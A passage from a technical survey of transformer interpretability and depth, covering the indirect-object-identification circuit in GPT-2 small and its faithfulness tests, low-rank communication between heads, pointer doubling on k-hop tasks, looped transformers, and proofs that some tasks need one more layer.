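If the logit difference falls, head 8.6 helps the model through the queries of 9.9. Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks indirect routes, such as one from 8.6 through another head to 9.9. The method can also test keys and values separately, so unlike Elhage and colleagues' ablation, it can detect Q- and K-composition.

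Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The three name movers had the largest positive effects on the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' OV matrices to the vectors of names. The same name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

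Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers found the circuit's remaining eight heads, the backup name movers, only after removing all three name movers. This removal reduced the logit difference by just 5 per cent. Some of the backup name movers had contributed little until then. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 began to increase it. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have encouraged this redundancy, but they did not test the idea.

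### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

One of Wang and colleagues' three criteria for a good circuit is faithfulness, which requires that the circuit alone perform about as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about particular names but keeps information about the sentence type. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

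A smaller circuit of 13 heads came even closer, with a gap of 0.1, although it left out the backup and negative heads and had only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. A circuit can therefore be faithful without including everything the model uses.

The completeness test is meant to detect what the circuit is missing. If nothing is missing, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the full model's. These sets mixed heads from several groups, such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacked.

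Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads whose removal made its contribution visible. With that set removed, also removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a low standard. Two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed it by only 0.04.

The circuit also leaves out how the MLPs contribute. Removing the first MLP reversed the model's preference between the two names. Removing any other MLP alone had little effect, but removing all of them after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1. The chain of heads therefore depends on processing that the researchers did not trace.

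Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that the 87 per cent depends heavily on how it is measured. When they removed individual links instead of whole heads, which fits the claim about a chain better, the median score was well above 100 per cent. The score was lower when they replaced outputs with those from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they ignored the positions at which each head is supposed to work.

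Scores also varied widely between individual sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. So the circuit matches the model on average, but often not on a particular sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is well defined only together with the method used to test it.

The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used an automatic method to rank the links that matter for this task. In a standard model, 512 links were enough for 70 per cent faithfulness, but 90 per cent required 4,000 and 95 per cent required 16,000. The few heads in a diagram of the chain may therefore capture its main steps, while many weak links account for the remaining faithfulness.

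### Sentences in which both names occur twice

Discarding the repeated name should fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding a short statement about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before the part in which John gives the drink. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time, though its logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. The original circuit had a higher logit difference than the full model, at 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23 and the circuit's rose to 3.17.

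The circuit's advantage came from how it was tested. The original circuit includes links into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because "Mary" occurred once in the sentences used to find the circuit. So the test removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated, which left only "John" for the S-inhibition heads to suppress. In the full model, head 8.6 split its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

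Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for these sentences with path patching. The new circuits used the same 26 heads, and added 10 links to the original 110 when "Mary" occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. These circuits reached 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference. The model thus handles the new sentences by feeding more positions into the same chain. How it selects which repeated name to suppress is less clear, but head 2.2 seems important because it attends mostly to whichever name came first.

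### How one head signals to another

A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, but the S-inhibition heads need far fewer to indicate which of two names to avoid. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that these heads send most of this signal along a single direction.

They started with the composition scores of Elhage and colleagues, but these did not reliably score the known pairs in the circuit above random pairs. So they split each head's matrix into parts with the singular value decomposition:

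W_OV = s₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄ u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction u, multiplies that number by a strength s, and writes the result along one fixed direction v. Merullo and colleagues computed the composition score for each part. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average part for its link to the queries of name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads each had one dominant part too. Two parts stood out for the V-composition link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads.

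They found no such part in the K-composition link between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. A likely reason is that this link has to convey which of many thousands of tokens came before, which is hard to do with one or two directions.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Deleting the dominant part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this preference by 7 to 14 per cent, although head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the dominant part of each of the four heads (4 parts out of 256), the preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so these parts carry a large share of the signal but not all of it.

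Replacing the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its dominant direction gave direct control of the signal, because the output no longer depended on the sentence. One sign made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and the opposite sign made it avoid the second. This confirms that the channel carries a position rather than a name.

Changing a subspace can produce misleading results, because an artificial signal may activate a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this illusion, but also found a direction in this same task that appeared to be genuine, for the position of the name. In a similar test, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal in their channels between pairs of sentences. The swap reduced the logit difference by 97.5 per cent and changed the preferred name in 35 per cent of cases. These results support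 their account, though the swap was somewhat less effective than using a direction optimised for the purpose, which reduced the logit difference by 111.5 per cent and changed the preferred name in 45.1 per cent of cases.

The same channels help GPT-2 small with a different task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, followed by the same list in another order with one item missing, and asked it to name the missing item. They could make the name mover attend to different positions in the list by setting the signals of three S-inhibition heads together. When they matched the setting to the right answer's position, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64 to 86 per cent. Accuracy on eight-item lists reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items.

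This shows that the name mover could have used a better signal than it received, but it doesn't give the model a new way of finding the answer, since the researchers had to know where the answer was. At around nine or ten items, the regions of the channel's three-dimensional space that correspond to different positions became small and broke up. The same combinations of heads were available for every list, so this limit comes from how much the channel can carry rather than from a shortage of possible chains.

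A smaller check in Pythia-160m suggests that the mechanism isn't unique to GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition head there that affects a later mover head mainly through one part of its matrix. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for subspaces that carry the choice of name in three GPT-2 models, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It examined the repeated name and the end of the prompt, where the S-inhibition heads read and write. Removing the subspaces at both positions left every model close to chance. Removing only one left five of the six models well above chance, so information about the choice appears to be available in more than one place. Because these results concern positions in the text, they don't establish that the larger models use the same chain of heads.

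### A simpler version that needs only one layer

The chain in GPT-2 small passes through at least three layers, or four if it includes induction. However, small attention-only models that Adhikari trained in 2025 solved a symbolic version of the task with only one layer and two heads, though one head was not enough.

Each sequence has two different names, a repeat of one of them and a final marker. With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences. The models had a width of 8 and no MLPs or layer normalisation. A model with no attention layer could only guess among all six names.

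In this fixed format, the third name is always the repeated one, so a one-layer solution is easy to construct. Suppose one head attends equally to the first two names and adds 0.5 to the logit of each, while a second head attends to the third name and subtracts 1 from its logit. The unrepeated name ends up with 0.5 and the repeated name with −0.5. Neither head uses the other's output or has to detect that a name has occurred twice.

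The trained model's sum-and-difference solution is related but more complicated, because its second head attends to both the third name and the unrepeated one. Without information about position, a model of the same shape was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

The model with two layers of one head each solved the task differently. Its first head gathered information at the position of the repeated name, and its second head read it from the final marker. This resembles the V-composition step in GPT-2 small. Adhikari tested the links by subtracting the first head's output from the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for queries, 93 per cent for values and 27 per cent for keys. The paper's abstract describes the composition as mainly through queries and keys, but the largest drops were for queries and values.

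Adhikari suggests that composition is easier to learn in training than having the two heads write independently to separate parts of the stream. A chain in a trained model shows how that model solves a task, but a shallower model may solve it in another way.

Models with the same number of layers can also differ in how they perform the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same size and shape, trained with different random seeds. By its measure, the smallest set of heads sufficient for indirect object identification had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. Wang and colleagues used a different measure, so this result doesn't replace their circuit of 26 heads. The result suggests, though, that some features of the circuit depend on how a particular model was trained.

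Adhikari's result doesn't show that GPT-2 small could do the task with one layer either. GPT-2 small has to handle sentences that vary in length and wording, its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the same heads also have to help predict all kinds of other text. Adhikari's models saw every possible sequence in training, and Adhikari doesn't establish how much more varied the sentences can become before two heads in one layer are no longer enough. Evidence that a task needs a certain depth has to be either a proof that shallower models can't do it with weights of a reasonable size, as with induction, or training runs in which shallower models fail at the same task.

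## Following chains of links in the prompt

In one task, a transformer must repeat the look-up of an induction head several times, with the result of each look-up determining the next. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, found that each additional layer roughly doubles the number of look-ups a small transformer can chain. Both a proof, which depends on a conjecture, and training runs support this result, making it the strongest case for an exponential benefit from depth.

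### The k-hop task

In the k-hop task, one hop is an induction head's look-up, from the current token to the token that followed its latest earlier occurrence. The model then makes a second hop from the token it has just found, and so on, moving further back in the text each time. If x_i is the token at position i, one hop leads to

find₁(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which x_{j−1} = x_i

and k hops lead to the position that results from applying find₁ k times. The answer is the token at that position, or a blank if the chain ends early.

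Sanford and colleagues use the sequence "baebcabebdea" as an example. The last letter is "a". The previous "a" is at position 6, and "b" follows it at position 7, so one hop gives "b". The previous "b" is at position 4, and "c" follows it at position 5, so two hops give "c". No "c" comes before position 5, so three hops give a blank.

The "e" at position 11 starts a longer chain. Its four hops lead to positions 9, 8, 4 and 2, where the letters are "b", "e", "b" and "a". A model that used its first layer to prepare the search and then one layer per hop would need five layers for this chain and 17 for a chain of 16 hops.

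### Pointer doubling

Transformers can do better because every position performs its look-up at the same time. Suppose the residual stream at each position includes that position's number. In the first layer, a head at each position finds the latest earlier occurrence of the same token and copies that occurrence's position number. Adding one to this number gives the target of the first hop, which the position stores as a pointer.

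In the second layer, the head at position 11 attends to its one-hop target, position 9, and copies the pointer stored there. Position 11 now has a pointer to its two-hop target, position 8. In the same layer, position 8 obtains a pointer to its own two-hop target, position 2. In the third layer, the head at position 11 attends to position 8 and copies that pointer, so position 11 now has a pointer to its four-hop target.

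| Position | Token | 1-hop target (after layer 1) | 2-hop target (after layer 2) | 4-hop target (after layer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | 2 | – | – |
| 8 | e | 4 | 2 | – |
| 9 | b | 8 | 4 | – |
| 11 | e | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | a | 7 | 5 | – |

A head in the fourth layer attends to position 2 and copies the "a". It could also copy an answer already computed at the position it attends to. For a chain of seven hops, for example, the head attends to the position four hops along the chain and copies the three-hop answer stored there.

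In general, Sanford and colleagues prove that

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers are enough for k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is four layers for up to 7 hops, six for up to 31 and twelve for up to 2,047. Their construction has a causal mask and one head per layer, and its width doesn't grow with the number of hops or the length of the text. It does assume that the parts of the model that handle single positions can compute any function, and that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length.

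Each doubling combines Q-composition with V-composition. The pointer at the head's own position determines where the head attends (Q-composition), and the head copies the pointer that an earlier layer wrote there (V-composition). Position 11's four-hop pointer therefore depends on four first-layer look-ups, at positions 11, 9, 8 and 4. The trees counted earlier include all four look-ups, whereas a path would include only one.

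But the same first-layer head performed all four look-ups, so doubling doesn't require many heads to choose from. It requires each layer's results to be available to the next layer at every position. The model must also be able to work out two stretches of a chain separately and then join them, which some tasks don't allow.

### What small transformers learned

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. The sequences had 100 tokens from an alphabet of four. Each model had to learn the task for every number of hops from 0 to 16, with the number drawn at random and included in the input.

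The six-layer model did well on chains of up to 16 hops, the five-layer model on up to 8 and the four-layer model on up to 4. For every number of hops k, a model appeared to need ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers to do well, the same number as in the construction. The logarithmic relation also held in wider models. When training data was limited, deeper models also generalised better.

The trained models' attention maps closely matched intermediate targets such as those in the table. This suggests that training found something like pointer doubling, and it is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, though Sanford and colleagues did not prove that training finds their solution. The mixture of short and long chains may have helped, since *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* showed for a related task that shorter examples can make long chains learnable.

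### Why fewer layers probably don't suffice

The argument that small transformers need this much depth compares them to a network of computers, none of which has enough memory for the whole input. In each round, every computer processes what it holds and sends messages to others. Computer scientists call this model Massively Parallel Computation and use it to study how to divide large jobs among many machines.

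A well-known conjecture says that such a network needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes each. Each node looks the same locally in both cases, so the computers have to combine information from far around the ring. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but many researchers base other results on it.

Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers. A small transformer that solved the k-hop task with much less depth would therefore lead to a faster method than the conjecture allows. So if the conjecture is true, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k. This result requires the number of hops to grow as a power of the text length, but no faster than the square root of that length. It also requires the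 width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than the number of hops.

This result gives a rate of growth, not an exact number of layers. It also doesn't apply to models that are wide compared with the number of hops, as most practical models are.

Conversely, a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any method that takes R rounds, if each computer's memory is small enough. Transformers can therefore find the connected parts of a graph using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance between two nodes in the same part.

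Architectures that process text sequentially can't use this shortcut. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on the conjecture, that for a text of N tokens such a network needs either at least k layers or a width at least proportional to N/k⁶. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens needs at least k of them, unless its size grows similarly. These bounds matter only for very long texts. For k = 16 hops, k⁶ is almost 17 million, so the bounds rule out nothing at the 100 tokens used in the experiments.

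### Between doubling and tripling

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the maximum number of steps a transformer can cover in a single pass. The prompts list links as pairs of tokens, such as "1 2" and "2 3", in any order. The last token is the starting point, and the model has to output the token a fixed number of steps along the chain.

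They assume that information moves by simple rules. In the first layer, the second token of each pair takes in the first. In every later layer, each position keeps what it has and takes in everything held by any earlier position that shares at least one token with it.

Suppose the pairs appear in order. After the second layer, the last position has the first link, while other positions have joined two links. In the third layer, the last position can add two more links, and in the fourth another four. The total after L layers is

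1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−2) = 2^(L−1) − 1

which is also the longest chain that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can handle in the k-hop construction.

Some orders allow more. If the links "1 2" and "3 4" both come before "2 3", the position with "2 3" can take in both neighbours at once and hold three links instead of two. Repeating this at every layer triples the stretches, and the last position can reach up to

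1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−2) = (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

steps. (The tripling comes from joining a stretch to its neighbours on both sides, so it has a different cause from the tripling in the work of Levine and colleagues, which came from queries, keys and values.)

| Layers | Steps covered in any order | Most steps in a favourable order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
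| 6 | 31 | 121 |

Tian and colleagues show that some orders reach the upper limit even with a causal mask. The limit applies only to models that follow the paper's rules, so a transformer that moves information in another way could exceed it. A transformer that does follow the rules may still fail to pick the right token out of everything it has gathered.

The rules also let each position store everything it takes in, which requires width. Pointer doubling needs less width because each position stores only a few numbers. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models with one head per layer on chains of three steps, and tested them on pairs that did not occur in training. Three layers were enough for three steps, but only when the residual stream was wide enough. Accuracy was 11.9 per cent at a width of 128, 72.2 per cent at 256 and 99.6 per cent at 512.

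A three-layer model's accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent with four steps and to 25.1 with five. When the pairs came in a suitable order, the model could solve four steps accurately but not five. These results fit the predicted limits of three and four steps, although the detailed tests covered only one depth.

### Looking ahead in a graph

Searching a graph, unlike following a chain, involves choices and dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study transformers that look for a path to a target by depth-first search. The model outputs one node at a time, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and going back a step if there isn't.

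Two layers are enough for this basic search because the model can attend to its earlier moves. The size of each layer (heads times width times precision) only has to grow in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of nodes in the graph. A single layer would have to grow in proportion to N² on graphs with many links, by an argument similar to the one for induction.

Extra layers let the model check, before each move, which neighbours lead to the target within a limited number of steps. Ma and Sojoudi construct such a model as follows:

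1. The first layer stores both ends of every link at one position.
2. The second layer records which nodes are one step away from each end.
3. Each of the following layers combines these records, which doubles the distance they cover.
4. The last layer checks whether the target is in the record of an unvisited neighbour and, if so, moves there. Otherwise it continues the ordinary search.

With k layers, where k is at least 3, the model can look ahead

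1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five and 17 with seven. This is the same doubling as in the k-hop task, except that each position stores a set of reachable nodes instead of one pointer. The width therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

The construction also differs from a standard language model in that its attention has no causal mask and the layers that build up the records have no softmax. A longer range doesn't guarantee a short search. The model moves to the first neighbour that can reach the target within range, even if another neighbour is closer to the target, and a longer range doesn't help while the target is still outside it.

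Ma and Sojoudi trained only the matrices that determine where the two second-layer heads of the two-layer model attend, and fixed the rest of that model in advance. The training graphs all had the same shape with different labels, but the learned rule generalised to random graphs with 16 nodes. This is evidence that training can find the basic search. They did not train the look-ahead model, so there is no evidence yet that training can find the exponential part.

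### The same layers run several times

In all these constructions, an extra layer adds both new heads and another step in which heads can use earlier results. Looped transformers add steps without adding heads by running the same block of layers several times, feeding each run's output into the next. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes looping as trading distinct parameters for more sequential computation.

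A block of two layers that runs three times has the same depth as a six-layer model and does the same amount of computation, but has a third of the parameters. It also has the same number of paths, (1 + H)⁶ for H heads per layer, but these paths pass through only 2H different heads. If a deep model's advantage came from a greater variety of heads, the looped model should do much worse than the six-layer model.

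Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared the two on the k-hop task, with 256 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give about 25.

| Distinct layers | 16 hops, run once | 16 hops, looped to depth 6 | 32 hops, run once | 32 hops, looped to depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 49.0 | 99.5 |
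| 2 | 68.8 | 99.9 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 99.9 | – | 99.6 | – |

One layer run six times did as well as six different layers, so on this task depth helps almost entirely by adding successive steps. The same held for adding 32 three-digit numbers, where a single layer scored 0 per cent when run once and 99.6 per cent when run twelve times.

However, the models in the table needed fewer layers than pointer doubling does. With three layers, the doubling construction covers 3 hops and the rules of Tian and colleagues allow at most 4, yet a three-layer model reached 97.2 per cent on 16 hops. Even a one-layer model scored well above chance. The models may have relied on regularities in the sequences or used width in place of depth, which the conditional lower bound permits.

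The result also depends on training. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) repeated the 32-hop task with its own data generator and one training run per model. Looped models again clearly outperformed shallow ones, but a model with six distinct layers reached 61 per cent, compared with the 99.6 per cent that Saunshi and colleagues reported.

On a harder task, symbolic arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others, accuracy rose gradually with the number of loops. A single layer scored 24.5 per cent when run once, 52.3 when run twice, 69.9 when run four times and 73.2 when run eight times, the same score as eight distinct layers.

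### One hop at a time

Looped models can even learn to follow chains that models with distinct layers fail to learn. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of hops, up to 15, from a starting node. A block of four layers run eight times solved the task in all five training runs. A model with 32 distinct layers and eight times as many parameters never solved it.

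The difference depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At a lower rate, the model with distinct layers succeeded in four of five runs and the looped model in all five. At a still lower rate, each succeeded only once. The 32 distinct layers could thus represent a solution, but training found it under fewer conditions. The looped models also started from different initial weights and received a signal that marked each loop, so looping may not explain the whole difference.

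Depth still mattered, since no model with a total depth of eight or less solved the task at the original learning rate. A ring of 16 nodes never requires more than eight hops, because the model can go round in either direction, and pointer doubling would need about five layers to cover eight hops. These models therefore needed more depth to learn the task than is theoretically required to represent it.

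Sesodia and colleagues also examined how the looped models reached their answers, by training simple classifiers to detect each intermediate node in the residual stream just before the answer. In most runs, the nodes became detectable one after another, at about one hop per loop when there were enough loops. With only four loops of eight layers, the model made several hops within a loop. Pointer doubling would instead jump to nodes two, four and eight hops away, so most of these models seem to have followed the chain one link at a time.

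To test whether the model used these intermediate nodes, the researchers replaced its state partway through with the state from a prompt that had the same ring but a different starting node. The model then finished the other prompt's walk. In two of three runs, this worked every time if the state was replaced after at least two loops. In the third run, it worked every time after at least six.

*SanSi* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a looped model trained on puzzles with up to eight dependent steps. On one type of puzzle, the model was at least 75 per cent accurate on up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. A conventional model with three times as many parameters reached 3 steps. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of loops. This is evidence that successive computation helps, but not that the number of steps grows exponentially.

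Running a loop more times than in training can help it follow longer chains, but only within a limited range. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) found this limit when it tested trained loops on harder graphs.

### More steps without more layers

*Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) adds steps by feeding the output of higher layers at one token into lower layers at the next token. Information can then pass through the layers again at every token, so the longest possible computation grows with the length of the text. But this means the model can no longer process all tokens of a training text at the same time.

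They added 15 to 45 such connections to existing language models and fine-tuned them, with about as many trained parameters as the unmodified models. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to more than 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

The gain was large on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 53.78 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 100 per cent with the new connections.

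Tang and Lu take this as strong evidence that limited depth restricts reasoning. But a model could compute the parity of 70 digits in only seven rounds by repeatedly combining them in pairs. A model of this size has more than seven layers, so the new connections probably made a solution easier to learn rather than making one possible.

### Loops in language models

Predicting ordinary text depends more on having distinct layers. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They compared it with blocks of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers, run once or looped to a depth of 24. Looping a block improved its predictions, but they remained worse than the 24-layer model's.

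On 19 further tasks, looping helped much more with reasoning, such as mathematical word problems, than with recalling facts. On the reasoning tasks, the looped models came close to the full model and sometimes beat it, although they had fewer parameters and predicted text less well. In a presentation of the work, Saunshi and Dikkala add that looped models reasoned better than ordinary models with the same prediction error.

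This is expected if chaining requires successive steps while storing facts in the weights requires parameters. However, extra loops improved accuracy only with the logarithm of the total depth, not exponentially, so each doubling of the depth added about the same amount.

Saunshi and colleagues also tried keeping all layers distinct while encouraging them to be similar during training. This preserved the advantage in reasoning without making predictions worse. A model can therefore benefit from repeating similar steps even when it has separate heads in every layer.

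*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compared looping with adding distinct layers in small language models trained on about 2 billion tokens. With parameters held equal, looping reduced the prediction error about a third as much as doubling the number of distinct layers did. With computation held equal, looping gave no improvement.

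## Tasks that need one more layer

The proof that small transformers need about log₂ k layers for k hops relies on a conjecture and gives only a rate of growth. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves without any conjecture that, for every fixed number of layers L, there is a task that a small transformer can solve with L + 1 layers but not with L, provided the prompt is long enough.

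### Composing functions in reverse order

In the sequential function composition task, the prompt contains L functions written out as tables, followed by a starting value and a query. The model looks up the starting value in the first function, the result in the second, and so on. From the second function on, each look-up also uses a number from the query. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, starting with the one the model applies last.

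With three functions, the model has to compute

r₁ = f₁(r₀)

r₂ = f₂(w₁, r₁)

r₃ = f₃(w₂, r₂)

where r₀ is the starting value and the query is (w₁, w₂). Here is a very small prompt, from top to bottom:

| Part | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| f₃ | (1,1)→5, (1,2)→8, (1,3)→2, (1,4)→7, (2,1)→3, (2,2)→1, (2,3)→6, (2,4)→4 | 8 |
| f₂ | (1,1)→3, (1,2)→1, (2,1)→4, (2,2)→2 | 4 |
| f₁ | 1→2, 2→1 | 2 |
| Starting value | 2 | 1 |
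| Query | (2, 1) | 1 |

Four layers with one head each can solve this, and all the work happens at the last token:

1. The first layer fetches the starting value, 2.
2. The second layer looks up 2 in f₁ and fetches 1.
3. The third layer takes w₁ = 2 from the query, looks up (2, 1) in f₂ and fetches 4.
4. The fourth layer takes w₂ = 1 from the query, looks up (1, 4) in f₃ and fetches 7, the answer.

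Each look-up supplies the query for the next, so the heads form a chain of Q-composition. The same method solves the task for L functions with L + 1 layers. The model can stay small because a head finds the right table entry by comparing binary codes, which need only about log₂ n bits to distinguish n entries. For a prompt of n tokens, the model's size therefore grows only polylogarithmically, as a fixed power of log n.

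### Why doubling doesn't work here

Pointer doubling requires different positions to compute different parts of the chain at the same time. Here, the positions that hold f₂ would have to look up entries in f₃ while the last token is still applying f₁. The entry (2,1)→4 comes after f₃ in the prompt, so a head at that position can read f₃. But whether the right entry is (1, 4) or (2, 4) depends on w₂. Only the last token holds w₂, and the causal mask prevents earlier positions from reading it.

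In this small example, the position could fetch both results, 7 and 4, and the last token could later pick the right one. Chen and colleagues rule this out by allowing so many values of w₂ that a small model can't store a result for each.

An encoder, such as BERT, has no causal mask, so its first layer can copy the query to every position. The remaining layers can then use the doubling method of Sanford and colleagues. Chen and colleagues show that 2 log₂ L + 1 layers are enough for L functions. For 64 functions, that is 13 layers, compared with 65 for the step-by-step method.

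A model with a causal mask could take the same shortcut if the query came at the start of the prompt, since every later position could then attend to it. The model therefore needs an extra layer per function partly because of the query's position in the prompt.

### How the proof works

Chen and colleagues model the transformer as a conversation, as in the proof that one small layer can't do induction. Here the conversation is between L + 2 people, lined up in the order of the prompt. Each person holds either one function, the starting value, or the query.

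Each layer becomes one round, in which everyone may question the people earlier in the row. A reply may contain at most about 2Hdp bits for each token the questioner holds, where H is the number of heads, d their dimension and p the number of bits per number. People forget a question as soon as they reply to it, because earlier positions in a transformer can't store anything about later ones. After L rounds, the person with the query must give the answer.

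In the first round, the person with the query doesn't know the starting value, so they can't ask for the right entry of f₁. There are far more possible versions of f₁ than possible replies, so many versions must produce the same replies. The proof keeps a set of these versions for which r₁ can still take many different values.

In the second round, the person with the query therefore still can't ask for the right entry of f₂. The people with f₂ and the later functions can't help, because they sit too early in the row to read f₁. The person with the starting value may already know r₁, but doesn't know the query. So many versions of f₂ again lead to the same messages, and the argument repeats for each function.

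After L rounds, the person with the query still can't distinguish between a large group of versions of the last function, and many values of the previous result are still possible. For every answer to be right, all the versions in the group would have to agree on every entry the person might need. The group contains more versions than can agree on all those entries, so at least two of them require different answers, but the person gives the same answer for both.

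The proof allows the MLPs to compute any function and covers any method of encoding positions, but it depends on the causal mask. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar limit for encoders would solve a long-standing problem about simple circuits, so that proof is probably much harder to find.

### The bound at real sizes

The theorem states that L layers can't solve the task if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

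The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. The table gives the resulting limit for a prompt of a million tokens, and the prompt length at which the limit would reach 12,288, the value for one layer of GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision.

| Layers | Limit on H · d · p for a million tokens | Tokens needed for a limit of 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | about 10⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1.06 | about 10¹⁰⁴⁷ |
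| 3 | 1.003 | about 10¹⁶⁷⁵⁰ |

The theorem therefore excludes no practical model. Chen and colleagues also assume that each number has at least log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits for a million tokens. Even a model with a single one-dimensional head then has H · d · p = 20, well above the limit. Under this assumption, the theorem excludes no model for prompts shorter than about 10³² tokens.

The theorem establishes how the required size grows with the prompt length n. A model with L layers must grow at least as fast as some power of n, while a model with L + 1 layers only has to grow as a power of log n. So there is no general way to remove a layer and make up for it with slightly more width or a better-designed MLP. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a 32-layer model to fail at 32 look-ups in a prompt of ordinary length. The size that L layers need may be far above the proven minimum, but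 the theorem doesn't show how far.

Later papers extend the method. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of conversation to prove new limits for transformers with a constant number of layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant. A small model with too few layers of ordinary attention for the task still can't do it with up to 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention (4,096 for two functions) added after each ordinary layer.

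One more layer can also help networks without attention. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) studies ReLU networks, which are built like MLPs. It proves that at every fixed depth of two or more layers, there are functions for which one more layer reduces the required width from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs. This is another result about what is possible in principle, since the proof uses input values that grow faster than any polynomial.

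### A task on which trained models follow the theory

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves a different separation that does show up at experimental scale. C-RASP is a small programming language based on counting. At each position in a string, a program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and add and compare such counts.

For example, a program can decide whether round brackets match by checking that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any position up to that point. The second check counts the positions that break this rule, and finding them requires counting the brackets up to each position. The program therefore has one count inside another, which gives it a depth of two.

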